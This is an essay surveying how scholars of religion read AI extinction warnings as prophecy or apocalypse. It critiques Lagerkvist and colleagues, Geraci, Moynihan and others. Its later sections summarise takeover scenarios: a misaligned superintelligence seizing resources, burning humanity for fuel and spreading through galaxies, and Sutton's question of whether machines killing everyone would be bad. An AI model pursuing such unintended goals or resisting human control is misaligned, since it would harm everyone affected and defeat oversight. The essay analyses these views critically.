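The article ends with Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, whose backstory includes the Butlerian Jihad, a war in which people destroyed the thinking machines. Ali writes that when the machine launches its crusades, "the wretched of the earth respond with jihād". In *A Butlerian Hauntology*, Ali (2025) returns to the story and asks what it might offer an Islamic response to AI. He traces it to "The Book of the Machines" in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), criticises Herbert for confusing jihad with crusade, and connects the story with the Luddites, the English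 textile workers who broke machinery. His position is close to that of Yudkowsky, who also wants to stop the machines, but Ali's reason is that AI extends an existing empire.

### Many gods instead of one

In 2024 a Jewish artist who works with AI took up Ali's argument in a paper for researchers in human-computer interaction. He criticizes transhumanists for claiming to speak for "all of humanity" while offering one future and one kind of salvation to peoples who have very different ideas of intelligence and spirit. He quotes Martine Rothblatt, a founder of the transhumanist religion Terasem, who wrote that God will be complete when everyone can joyfully experience "techno immortality", a goal that leaves no obvious place for people who don't want it.

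He calls this a monotheistic bias and proposes "polytheistic AI", meaning many systems built on the values of different peoples. His examples include Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thinkers who describe people and machines as possible partners with obligations to each other. To weaken the influence of the single story, he retells Genesis with several gods, drawing on the plural form of Elohim, the Hebrew word for God there. He presents this as an experiment that other Jews may find heretical. He also warns that Oskar Goldberg, the philosopher he borrows from, tied gods to peoples in a way that can lead towards fascism.

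The proposal is a better response to the promises about AI than to the warnings. A community that doesn't want to upload its members can refuse and build a different kind of AI, but that wouldn't stop somebody else's AI from killing them. The artist treats the AI safety movement as an extension of transhumanism and hardly discusses whether its fears might be correct. He also lists Anthropic, a company that sells AI models, among non-profit organisations, which blurs the difference between people who warn about the technology and people who make money from it.

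His remedy is also hard to reconcile with Ali's own religious commitments. Hickman had treated rival gods as equals on a shared earth, and Ali objected that this reduced them all to fantasies of the same kind. He cited the Sufi thinker Ibn 'Arabi, for whom God is both beyond the world and present in it, and denied that bringing the divine and the human closer together requires polytheism. A Muslim who believes in one God for all people would have as much reason as a transhumanist to refuse a place in the artist's pantheon.

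## Scholars on AI extinction warnings since 2023

When Ali wrote about existential risk in 2019, few people outside philosophy and AI research used the term. Since the warnings of 2023, scholars have been able to study famous speakers and widely read texts. The closest reading is by Amanda Lagerkvist, a media scholar at Uppsala University; Blaženka Scheuer, who teaches Old Testament at Lund University; and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna. They compare specific statements about AI with specific verses of the Hebrew Bible.

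They compare people who talk about AI with prophets, whereas Geraci compared books about robots with apocalypses. Their article moves freely between prophecy and apocalypse, but prophets such as Jeremiah warned their own society of a disaster that it might still avert by changing its ways, while the angel in 4 Ezra describes an end that God has already decided. Someone who asks governments to reduce the risk of extinction is more like Jeremiah, so prophecy is the better comparison for the 2023 statement.

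### Prophetic memory

The authors use the term "prophetic memory" for the unconscious reuse of biblical patterns of prophecy by people who speak about AI. They take the underlying idea from the memory researcher Astrid Erll, who argues that a group can keep using simplified patterns from its past without intending to or noticing. For example, people who say that "the writing is on the wall" seldom think of the book of Daniel, where the phrase comes from.

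The pattern here is the role of a prophet who appears in a crisis, understands it better than other people do, warns of disaster and points to a way out. The authors argue that prominent people in AI fall into this role when they speak about the future, and that their listeners, who have absorbed the same pattern, treat them as authorities. For Erll, such patterns are powerful because nobody notices them, so people are likely to repeat them without question.

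Lagerkvist and colleagues draw on psychology to explain how a memory can influence ideas about the future. Martin Conway and colleagues found that people imagine their own futures using what they remember. Lagerkvist and colleagues assume that cultures do something similar, so that a culture with prophets in its past will imagine the arrival of AI in a prophetic way. They call this assumption their "point of departure" and offer no separate evidence for it.

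The unconscious part of Lagerkvist and Scheuer's theory is hard to test. If a speaker quotes the Bible, he clearly remembers it, and if he never mentions it, they can say that the memory is implicit. They also write that none of their subjects explicitly claims a link with Jewish or Christian prophecy. This is wrong about at least one of them, the investor Peter Thiel. In an Associated Press article that the National Catholic Reporter carried, Thiel says of modern technology's apocalyptic side that "perhaps it's strange not to try to relate it to the biblical tradition". Lagerkvist and Scheuer have written elsewhere about people who refer to scripture directly, so they know that the memory isn't always implicit.

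### How the authors chose their material

The authors began with people who were prominent in the international press in 2023. They then followed each text to others, a method called snowballing, and collected books, interviews, tweets and news reports from the previous decade and from 2024. They searched for AI together with words such as "apocalypse", "doomsday scenarios" and "end times", and also picked texts that displayed the kinds of rhetoric they wanted to examine. The speakers include Altman, Musk, Hinton, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the authors call such men "pastoral bros".

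This is a reasonable way to find passages for close reading, and the authors say they didn't aim for a complete survey. But searching for "apocalypse" partly guarantees the result, since it finds articles that contain the word, often because a journalist put it there. The authors also had no comparison group. Epidemiologists and economists also warn of disaster in the same newspapers, claim special knowledge and recommend a way out. If they sound just as prophetic, the pattern is common to expert warnings in general and not specific to AI.

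### Harari and Jeremiah

The most detailed reading compares a sentence in Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) with Jeremiah 4:23–26. Harari writes that if people mishandle AI, it might put out "the light of consciousness itself" and turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness". In the Jeremiah passage, the prophet sees chaos on the earth and no light in the heavens. The mountains shake, the people and birds have gone, and the cities lie in ruins.

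Jeremiah reverses the creation story. In Genesis 1 the earth is dark and chaotic until God creates light, so a sky without light belongs to a world in which nothing can live. According to the paper, Harari's image is similarly chilling. The paper also connects his phrase "human domination on earth" with the command in Genesis that people should "have dominion" over other creatures. It finds hope in the comparison too, because in the Bible a prophet's presence meant that God still cared about the people and that some of them might survive. Harari likewise suggests that humans can keep control of AI if they are careful.

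This is the best of the readings because the likeness is specific. Jeremiah and Harari both go beyond human death and describe the whole cosmos going dark. But the quotation from Jeremiah ends just before he attributes the ruin to God's "fierce anger". Harari describes a mistake rather than a divine punishment. His darkness would also be permanent, while in Jeremiah's next verse God says he will not "make a full end".

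The passage is also weak evidence of unconscious memory. Light is a common metaphor for consciousness, so Harari may not have needed a biblical model. If he did use one, he may have done so knowingly, because he grew up in Israel, where schools teach the Hebrew Bible.

### Harari and Amos

Harari says that he isn't a prophet. The authors reply that Amos also denied being one. Amos had gone to the northern kingdom of Israel to announce its destruction, and its leaders told him to go home and prophesy there. He answered, "I am no prophet nor a prophet's son", but said that God had told him to prophesy to Israel. The authors conclude that being called to prophesy makes someone a prophet, and that people will see anyone who foretells the future in this way as a prophet, whatever he calls himself.

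The comparison uses only half of Amos's answer. He denied being a prophet in order to claim a higher authority, a direct order from God, and the paper quotes nothing similar from Harari. If accepting the title of prophet and refusing it are both signs of a prophet, nothing a speaker says about himself could count against the theory.

The reading makes more sense as a claim about audiences, who may treat someone as a prophet against his wishes. The paper offers some evidence for this, quoting a profile in *The Atlantic* that gives Harari a "monastic aura" and noting his influence on technology executives such as Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg.

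### Altman and the Hebrew words for seer

The weakest reading is of the verb "see". In 2022 the investor Reid Hoffman asked Altman what business opportunities large AI models would create. Altman guessed that the language models "we'll see in the coming years" would pose the first serious challenge to Google's search engine. The authors point out that two Hebrew titles for a prophet, *rō'eh* and *ḥōzeh*, come from verbs of seeing, and they think Altman's way of talking about the future recalls the biblical seers.

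They concede that the phrase may sound "rather generic and commonplace" but reply that what matters is who says it. If the speaker makes the difference, though, the verb isn't evidence of anything. "We'll see" here means only that such models will exist, and Altman foresaw competition between search engines. They also change his "I would guess" to "I think" when they restate the sentence, which makes him sound surer than he was.

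A later part of the interview would have better supported their comparison of Altman to a seer. Altman said many experts expected AI only to repeat what people already knew, and that they would be surprised when it added to scientific knowledge. Here he does claim to see something others have missed. His prediction has since come true, which makes him a good forecaster but doesn't show whether he resembles a seer.

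### Yudkowsky's timeline

The paper quotes Yudkowsky from an interview by Tom Lamont, published in *The Guardian* in 2024. Yudkowsky said that, if forced to put a number on it, he thought humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", though it could be two years or ten. The paper treats this as a story in which everything ends and a new era of superintelligence begins.

They do not quote a biblical verse alongside Yudkowsky's estimate. The nearest parallel is probably the end of the book of Daniel, where a heavenly figure gives the number of days until the end, first as 1,290 and then as 1,335. But Yudkowsky reluctantly gave a wide range, as a geologist might when a reporter asks about a volcano.

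Lamont, the journalist, supplied most of the religious imagery in this example. He wrote of "God-level" superintelligence and told readers to imagine a "Terminator-like apocalypse". The paper acknowledges that he and Yudkowsky created the story together. It likewise describes Hinton as "hit by a flame of insight", which sounds like the conversion of Paul, but Hinton said only that he had suddenly switched his views. Imagery supplied by observers is evidence of how they hear the warnings, but not that the speakers remember the prophets.

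### A prophet without a god

The authors call it a "notable difference" that biblical prophets spoke for God, unlike people who speak about AI. But they suggest that technical knowledge gives the modern speaker an outside source of authority in much the same way. If such a source is enough to make someone a prophet, the term also covers any expert who speaks from technical knowledge, such as a doctor explaining a blood test.

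The paper's better argument is that people find AI less frightening when someone seems to understand it and can speak about it, even if he brings bad news. Altman fits this description. At Davos in 2024 he said that he had "a lot of empathy" for people's nervousness about companies like his, and that he believed the problem was manageable. The paper calls this mixture of threat and reassurance a "productive ambivalence" and argues that it helps the industry attract investment.

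Yudkowsky is much less reassuring. In the passage the authors quote from *Time*, he says that humanity is not ready and is not on track to become ready. Another of their examples is Tesla's armoured-looking Cybertruck. When deliveries began in 2023, Musk joked that the apocalypse could arrive at any moment. The authors interpret the truck as reassurance about a world that AI has ended, though the joke they quote doesn't mention AI.

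### Are optimists now "aberrations"?

Lagerkvist and colleagues say that people who spoke about AI used to bring good news, and that optimistic voices are now "aberrations". Their only source for this is a July 2023 *Guardian* article whose headline says that AI's benefits "may yet outweigh its very real dangers". Their own searches would have missed many optimists, because optimists have little reason to write about doomsday.

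Optimistic predictions about AI have been easy to find since 2023. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a future in which AI helps defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty, perhaps within five to ten years. In 2025 Kurzweil told the Associated Press that people would be "a million times more powerful" by 2045. The essayist Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, quotes Musk's prediction that "Money won't matter in 2036". Kahn first considered this as economics, then decided it was a religious vision of an ideal future.

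These are some of the most powerful people in the industry, and Musk has also warned that AI could destroy civilisation. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (September 2026), Mudd described humanity as facing two incompatible visions, a Silicon Valley utopia and an incomprehensible disaster.

Public interest in the warnings has also risen and fallen. Optimists may have looked like aberrations in the newspapers of mid-2023, but not for long. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) describes how people moved on after 2023 and began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026) reports that this "lit the world on fire",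 partly because two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within the decade above ten per cent.

### Hope and fear as one story

Other scholars explain the likeness without a theory of memory. Isbrücker's 2024 paper, which takes its title from Roko's Basilisk, starts from what Kate Crawford and Alex Campolo call "enchanted determinism". Because even engineers often can't explain how an AI system reached its answer, people may treat the system as magical and its effects as inevitable, whether they expect those effects to be wonderful or terrible.

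Isbrücker calls both expectations apocalyptic because in each, history moves along a fixed line, people are divided into two groups, and AI has an otherworldly power. In religious apocalypses, the elect enter paradise and the others are left out. Isbrücker suggests that people hopeful about AI imagine themselves among the elect, and fearful people among the others. Unlike Singler's "mind out of place", this could explain why two people who expect the same machine feel differently about it.

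The idea fits a warning of extinction less well, because extinction leaves no elect and kills even the people who built the machine. Determinism is also a poor description of campaigners who want to stop AI, since they must believe that people can still choose. Isbrücker cites a 2023 Pew Research Center canvass as evidence of anxiety. In it, 37 per cent of technology experts were more concerned than excited about coming digital changes, and 18 per cent were more excited than concerned. Many of their worries were about profit, surveillance and misinformation, so the figures are weak evidence of fear that the world will end.

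Isbrücker thinks that AI is "functionally still just a tool" and that apocalyptic language hides the people who control it. It was easier to call AI just a tool in 2024 than it is now, when companies use AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The warnings also do not require AI to be more than a tool, as Bostrom's paperclip example shows.

In *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, the sociologist Mascareño (2024) argues that apocalyptic stories provide a script that turns the present into a moral test. They present a catastrophe as "inevitable yet avoidable through current intervention", which justifies political action and persuades people to fund it. He sees this script in discussions of AI and thinks it can oversimplify causes, crowd out other possible futures, and encourage ritual where people need explanation.

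"Inevitable yet avoidable" accurately describes many of the warnings, in which disaster is certain only if people carry on as they are. Yudkowsky, for example, told readers of *Time* that everyone would die "if we go ahead on this". Mascareño's charge of ritual suits the one-sentence statement of 2023, which committed its signatories to nothing. It suits a detailed proposal to limit the training of AI systems less well, because anyone making such a proposal has to explain which systems are dangerous and why.

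Russell Johnson (2026) of the University of Chicago Divinity School discusses the same condition in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, an essay that Religion News Service also published. He observes that both kinds of prophecy usually make survival conditional. Some people will survive if they are faithful, or if developers align AI with human values. He adds that believers can find talk of the end reassuring, since they are on the side of the God who can bring it about. The first comparison is fair, though ordinary warnings are often conditional too. The second comparison fits executives who expect to control a superintelligence much better than it fits people who expect it to kill them.

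### Essays from the Social Science Research Council

In one of several essays on AI and religion published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, Thelot divides stories about the end of the world into six stages. The world is in a bad state, a prophet gives a warning, and a time of suffering follows. Humanity's survival is in doubt until someone intervenes, and finally a perfect age begins. In the AI version, people have weak bodies and limited minds, they are promised that technology will free them, and many lose their jobs. A misaligned superintelligence then threatens to kill everyone, but researchers solve the alignment problem in time and abundance follows.

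The list works only because Thelot combines two groups' stories. The complaint about the body, the promise and the perfect age come mostly from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the threat of extinction comes from people who fear AI. Someone who believes only in the threat has a story without a rescue. Thelot also says that in both the Christian and the AI versions, paradise requires the catastrophe. But Yudkowsky and others who warn about AI want to prevent the catastrophe, and none of them thinks it would do any good.

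The Council's site on religion and secularism, The Immanent Frame, ran a group of essays in 2026 that began with a panel at the University of Toronto. In the introduction, *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen describe the singularity as "an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God". They also think that people who debate alignment forget how much humans disagree about values. *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), also in The Immanent Frame, raises a related worry, that aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley engineers could itself do harm. Both essays raise good questions about what a powerful AI should do, but these questions don't weaken a warning of extinction, because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that they don't want to be killed.

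Stef Aupers, a sociologist at Leuven University, draws a different comparison, between AI and spirits. In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*, he recalls four months of fieldwork in Silicon Valley, begun in 2001, during which he interviewed about forty people who worked on AI, virtual reality and other new technologies. Some of them hoped for salvation in Kurzweil's sense. One programmer told him, "I will become a god!" But programmers also described complex software as an unpredictable "black box" that seemed to have a spirit of its own. A software designer said that people would bargain with artificial intelligences as their ancestors had bargained with spirits, because the machines would be too complex to understand.

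Aupers calls this animism, the belief that things in the world have spirits. He draws on the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who thought people turn to magic when they face forces they cannot understand or control. Fear of losing control is also central to the warnings of extinction, so Aupers may be closer to their source than scholars who look for it in the book of Revelation. His interviews also have the advantage of letting people who built computer systems speak in their own words.

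However, the evidence is about twenty-five years old, and Aupers doesn't report that any of the programmers expected human extinction. Most of those who warn of extinction today want to control a superintelligence rather than bargain with it, and some want nobody to build one.

### Bucar on eschatology and conduct

Liz Bucar, a scholar of religion at Northeastern University, brought the comparison to a general audience in August 2026. *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (Bucar, 2026) argues that technology leaders' beliefs about the future are influencing how they develop AI in private. She defines eschatology as a person's beliefs about where things are heading and what this means for the present. In TIME, she gives the examples of Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist who thinks people can build a better future with free childcare and buses, and Stephen Miller,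 an architect of the American crackdown on immigration who wants to recover a better future that he thinks the country has lost.

This definition of eschatology is broad enough to include both extinction warnings and the view that AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology. The term is therefore fair to both sides but doesn't distinguish between them. Bucar is mainly interested in conduct, and she argues that what people believe is coming determines what they feel obliged to do now.

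The events at Anthropic complicate this. Coxon and Hubinger both believed AI could kill everyone, but Coxon resigned while Hubinger kept leading the company's alignment research. Samuel Marks, the other colleague who supported Coxon, said competition keeps people building even when they are alarmed. Their expectations were much the same, so something else must explain why they acted differently.

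### Geraci since 2023

Geraci has continued to write about AI but hasn't applied his four features to extinction warnings. In *Religion among Robots* (2024), he again defines Apocalyptic AI by its promises of salvation and immortality. He writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that equals people across all mental abilities, was still "far away on the horizon" in 2023.

Geraci mentions Yudkowsky only in connection with the worry that machines won't share human values. He worries instead that they will share them "all too well" and pursue power and profit. Most of the article is about how people should treat a machine that became their equal. He expects such a machine would want to join religious communities, and that people would recognise its intelligence partly for that reason.

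Geraci also discusses empire, which Ali had accused him of neglecting. Drawing on Chidester, he describes how European colonists in southern Africa said that the Khoikhoi had no religion when the colonists wanted Khoikhoi land, but recognised their religion in times of relative peace. He fears that people might deny religion to intelligent machines for similar reasons. He is therefore more concerned about what humans might do to machines than about the reverse.

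In 2025 he told the Associated Press that religious language about AI had hardly changed since he began studying it, but that "What was once very weird is kind of everywhere". He was talking about the spread of the old hopes. Scholars who extend his thesis to people who fear extinction go further than he has.

### The comparison in the press

The Associated Press published its report, by Krysta Fauria, in late summer 2025. She called Hinton "a modern-day prophet" and collected religious remarks from people in the industry. Hinton said that AI "really is godlike", and Kurzweil eventually agreed that AI was his religion. She also quoted Geraci and Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature at the University of Naples L'Orientale. Agostini explained, "In the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative." Fauria concluded that hopeful visions of AI are more apocalyptic, in the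 historical sense, than frightening ones, which is more careful than much of the academic writing.

Some of the people she quoted were using the comparison to criticise each other. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, called the heads of the four big American AI companies "modern-day prophets with four different versions of the Gospel" and described the race to build superhuman AI as a "pseudoreligious pursuit". Lagerkvist and colleagues count Tegmark himself as a prophet, although he uses the comparison here much as they do.

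The comparison became more hostile in the spring of 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home. Police arrested a man who had said he feared AI would cause human extinction. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reports that Andreessen blamed the "Proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", while Yudkowsky condemned the attack and said that "only law can prevent extinction". Most of the report concerns the philosopher Émile Torres, a former evangelical Christian and former transhumanist. Torres argues that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up belong to one "secular religion", because both hope that humanity will eventually transform itself and settle the universe. The two groups disagree mainly about when it will be safe to build the machines.

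Ozy Brennan, a writer from the community around LessWrong, objected that the two sides expect different technologies. Brennan thinks Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety expect it to either kill everyone or make everyone immortal. If Brennan is right, the people who fear AI are the more apocalyptic side, and Andreessen is the one who doesn't fit the religion Torres describes.

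In June, Religion News Service opened *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) by saying that "a theology of sorts" had been developing in Silicon Valley. The agency's May report quotes neither Geraci nor Singler. Its other critics are Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, who agrees with Torres, and the philosopher Seth Lazar, who finds Torres's account "highly polemical". Unlike the Associated Press, the agency didn't quote a specialist in ancient apocalypses who could explain what "apocalypse" used to mean.

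## Is an extinction warning still apocalyptic?

Ancient writers of apocalypses frightened their readers but also promised them a better world. Someone who says only that AI will kill everyone makes no such promise. That warning is apocalyptic by CenSAMM's definition but not by Collins's. Lagerkvist and colleagues raise the difficulty only in a footnote, where they say that Geraci had in mind a sense of estrangement "followed by rebirth through magical transformation", whereas more recent talk about AI concerns disaster and extinction. They keep using his term without asking whether it still fits.

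### How the argument changed

Since 2010 scholars of religion have changed the texts they study, the meaning they give to "apocalyptic" and the complaint they make.

| Scholars | Texts or people studied | Meaning of "apocalyptic" | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geraci (2010) | Popular science books by roboticists and inventors | A divided world gives way to a new one, where people live for ever in purified bodies | Religious promises influence spending on technology, and nobody discusses them as religion |
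| Singler (2019) | A student conference and an online forum | Geraci's pattern, extended to fear of AI | None; she wants to explain people's anxiety |
| Lagerkvist and colleagues (2026) | Interviews, posts and books by famous speakers | The world is about to end and a new era to begin | The AI industry gains power when its leaders speak like prophets |

In his 2010 article, Geraci called the ideas in the robotics books "cryptotheologies" and warned that people who let them guide public debate were also accepting particular reasons for funding robotics. In his best example, Congress invited Kurzweil to speak for a bill for a nanotechnology research programme, and Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with getting Congress to double its spending in the field. He wanted people to debate the religious part of these promises openly. Lagerkvist and colleagues go further and want to weaken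 the industry's influence over how people picture the future.

Lagerkvist and colleagues follow Geraci in choosing material that had reached a large public, but they don't apply his four features to it. They rely more on a definition by Lorenzo DiTommaso, a scholar of apocalyptic literature. For him, apocalypticism assumes a hidden, transcendent reality and a present world in which two irreducible forces, usually good and evil, oppose each other. Lagerkvist and colleagues also find "two camps or opposing forces" in talk about AI, but the camps they describe are people who want to speed up AI development and people who want to slow it down. Most political disputes have two camps, and neither of these is a cosmic power. DiTommaso's condition of a transcendent reality is even harder to meet, because a person who thinks a machine will kill everyone need not believe in anything beyond the physical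 world.

Scholars' treatment of people who fear AI changed most. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote an essay for *Wired* warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make human beings an endangered species. In 2010 Geraci cited him among the critics who thought that the religion in the apocalyptic writers' robotics books taught people to value human bodies and lives too little. By 2026, scholars were counting people like Joy as apocalyptic writers too.

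### Moynihan on apocalypse and extinction

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the best case that this was a mistake. In *X-Risk* (2020), a history of how people discovered that their species could die out, he argues that the idea of human extinction is modern and that for most of our species' existence nobody could have had it. He thinks other writers overlooked this because they stressed what today's fears have in common with old ones.

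Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse from extinction by what each does to the meaning of everything before it. In a religious apocalypse, God puts right every injustice, and people can finally see what history was for. In an extinction, the only creatures who care about right and wrong disappear, and nothing in the physical universe that remains tends to bring back what they valued. In a later essay for the magazine *Noema*, *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he writes that "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction heralds only the ending of sense". On the FUTURES Podcast, he called extinction "the end of all ability to retrospect", which includes the ability to regret the mistakes that caused it.

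In 4 Ezra, humanity is extinct for a week, but God survives and will still judge the dead. In Moynihan's terms, then, the extinction never endangered anything of value.

Moynihan argues that the idea arrived late because people used to think value was indestructible. They assumed that nature never leaves a possibility unused for ever, so anything lost would come back. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, a timeline adapted from his book, includes the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote of humankind perishing but believed that time restores whatever is lost. Around 1300, theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a world with no human minds, which they thought God could have made but were sure he never would. Later, educated Europeans supposed that other planets were full of people much like themselves, so the destruction of one world mattered little because another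 would replace it.

This confidence weakened in the eighteenth century. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth perished, our species would go with it and not return. In 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated how likely a comet was to hit the Earth. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) describes a plague that kills humanity but leaves the rest of nature alive, and Moynihan thinks it is the first proper depiction of such an end. Governments later became concerned with extinction because of nuclear weapons.

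People who expect a last judgement may need only to be ready for it, but people who expect extinction have to prevent it, since nobody else will. Moynihan therefore calls the discovery that humanity could go extinct "one of our crowning achievements". The podcast Hear This Idea introduces his work with the claim that "no laws of nature or outside forces secure us" against such risks, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil thought they had found such a law.

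Moynihan isn't neutral, because he also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and people in that field have a reason to want their subject kept apart from religion. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls him the institute's "informal in-house historian" and criticizes *X-Risk* for never mentioning eugenics. The omission is a reason to doubt his picture of the discovery as a triumph of the Enlightenment, but it doesn't affect the distinction, which readers can check by comparing 4 Ezra with *The Last Man*.

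Moynihan also qualifies his own argument in the *Noema* essay. He still holds that extinction and apocalypse are distinct ideas, but he thinks old religious needs can distort how people talk about extinction. He follows the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who argued that Christianity taught Europeans to expect answers to certain questions, such as what the whole of history is for. When Christianity's answers no longer convinced people, they stretched newer ideas to answer the same questions. Moynihan now suspects that he did this himself at the end of *X-Risk*, where he considered whether intellect might finally triumph over nature.

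The essay gives several examples of such stretching. Some people who worry about AI expect that a superintelligence with the right goals would settle every human disagreement for good, which resembles the Christian hope for a thousand years of peace. Some also want to fill the universe with conscious minds. Moynihan points out that earlier believers thought God had already done this. Astronomers have found no sign of minds elsewhere, so filling the universe has become a task for people.

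AI is hard to classify under Moynihan's distinction. A superintelligence that killed everyone would itself survive, whereas a comet might leave no minds behind. If the machine had experiences and cared about things, meaning would not end with the last human. Moravec takes this view when he calls robots our children, and so do some AI researchers. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has imagined the machines killing us all and asked whether that would be so bad. Anyone who thinks the successors would deserve the universe can see human extinction as history reaching its goal. Whether extinction by AI is more like extinction by comet or the apocalypse in Revelation therefore depends on what kind of mind would survive.

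### What Yudkowsky and Soares predict

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer that question by predicting a wasteland. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. Engineers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what goals a system will end up with. A superintelligence, they argue, would have goals that people had not intended and could take whatever it needed to achieve them.

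The ninth chapter follows one such machine as far as the authors think physics allows. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, lists the machine's technologies, which include molecular machines, computers the size of stars and a way to draw hydrogen out of stars to burn it more efficiently. The machine boils the oceans by using them as coolant. Hundreds of millions of years later, it may meet aliens. The authors say the details are speculative and don't matter much, and that they wanted readers to see that the damage would not stop at the Earth.

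Soares describes the result more fully in a parable on another page of the site, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* A new superintelligence burns all humans for fuel, then the rest of life on Earth, and then the young civilisations it finds around other stars. It fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows, because its training happened to leave it with a drive to make something like them. Nobody watches the shows, and the machine, which never had feelings, took itself apart long ago to make more of them.

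This is extinction in Moynihan's sense, even though something very intelligent survives for a while. It also involves no judgement. In 4 Ezra some people go to the furnace and others to paradise, but Soares's machine kills the children of Earth and of the aliens alike.

### Geraci's four features in an extinction warning

The writers Geraci studies rank the mind above the body. Yudkowsky and Soares share one of their premises, that a mind could run on transistors, and say they would care about such a mind's welfare. But they don't treat flesh as a prison, and they deny that they think "AIs bad, humans good". They do value minds that feel far above machinery that only calculates. This division differs from Moravec's, because a computer the size of a star would be worthless to them if it felt nothing. Their view partly matches the dualism Geraci identifies, but they don't describe the present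 world as a struggle between feeling minds and unfeeling machinery.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not alienated in Geraci's sense either. They warn of losing the world as it is, and they write of the families and friends most readers want to protect. Someone who felt trapped in the present order would have less reason to fear its end. They do complain that humanity is "radically ill-equipped" to build a superintelligence now, but they think people could fix this by stopping and learning more. Moravec thought people would have to leave the human brain behind.

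The new world is the most interesting of the four features because it is physically almost the same in both accounts. A machine spreads from Earth and turns matter into computers. Kurzweil saw this as the universe waking up, while Yudkowsky and Soares see "a vast and spreading wasteland". They disagree about whether there would be anyone in the machinery. For Geraci, the new world had to free its inhabitants from what was wrong with the old one. The wasteland has no inhabitants, so it would not count as a new world in his sense.

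Purified bodies are missing altogether. People in the scenario don't get new bodies, and the machine uses up the ones they have.

So an extinction warning matches part of one feature of Geraci's pattern and, on a generous reading, the outline of another. It also lacks the guarantee that his writers found in evolution, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't think extinction is inevitable. Their book's title begins with "If", and the publisher says that AI will end humanity "unless we change course". In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they report that some officials in Washington agree with them but can't solve the problem until many more officials, there and abroad, get involved.

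Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded as if the outcome were fixed. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's April 2022 post announcing that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Even taken seriously, it would not have been apocalyptic, because it offered readers a better way to die but no hope of anything afterwards.

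### The paradise outside the warning

The test gives a different result if it also covers Yudkowsky and Soares's hopes. They write on the book's website that humanity should one day build a superintelligence, after coming to understand it far better. They say they long for humanity to explore new worlds and transform itself along the way. They would like to see galaxies full of happy civilisations, some very strange, and stars "filled with love and wonder and joy".

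Yudkowsky's fiction goes further, looking ahead to a time when humanity's descendants live among the stars. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay about the different things people on LessWrong fear, quotes the passage from his long story *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. These descendants won't teach children about ancient Earth until the children are old enough to bear it, and the children will weep to learn that death ever existed. In the essay's view, LessWrong as a whole is driven by the "age-old quest to defeat death".

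When this material is included, most of Geraci's features reappear. The complaint about death is the one he found in *Mind Children*. The new world is a universe of flourishing minds, and people will have changed themselves to live in it, although the website doesn't say they will upload their minds. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, therefore accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind a concern for safety.

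Torres is right that Yudkowsky and Soares don't oppose superintelligence forever. The word "hiding" is unfair, because they published these hopes on the book's website. In the Truthdig version, Torres also writes that they "don't actually care" if our species goes extinct, but Yudkowsky and Soares call the killing of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". The accusation makes more sense if extinction includes people gradually turning into something else, which the two would accept if people chose it and it went well. But most readers of a book with that title will take extinction to mean that everyone dies.

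Yudkowsky and Soares's hopes should count in a study of the two men, but not in a judgement on their warning. Geraci combined several books and essays to reconstruct what Moravec believed, and a scholar who read Yudkowsky in the same way, including his fiction, could fairly call him an apocalyptic writer. But Yudkowsky and Soares rightly say that their hopes for other minds are not important to the book's main argument. The argument is the same for someone who has no interest in other galaxies and wants to see their grandchildren grow up. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a number of national security professionals praised the book before publication, but their praise is not evidence that they expect death to be abolished.

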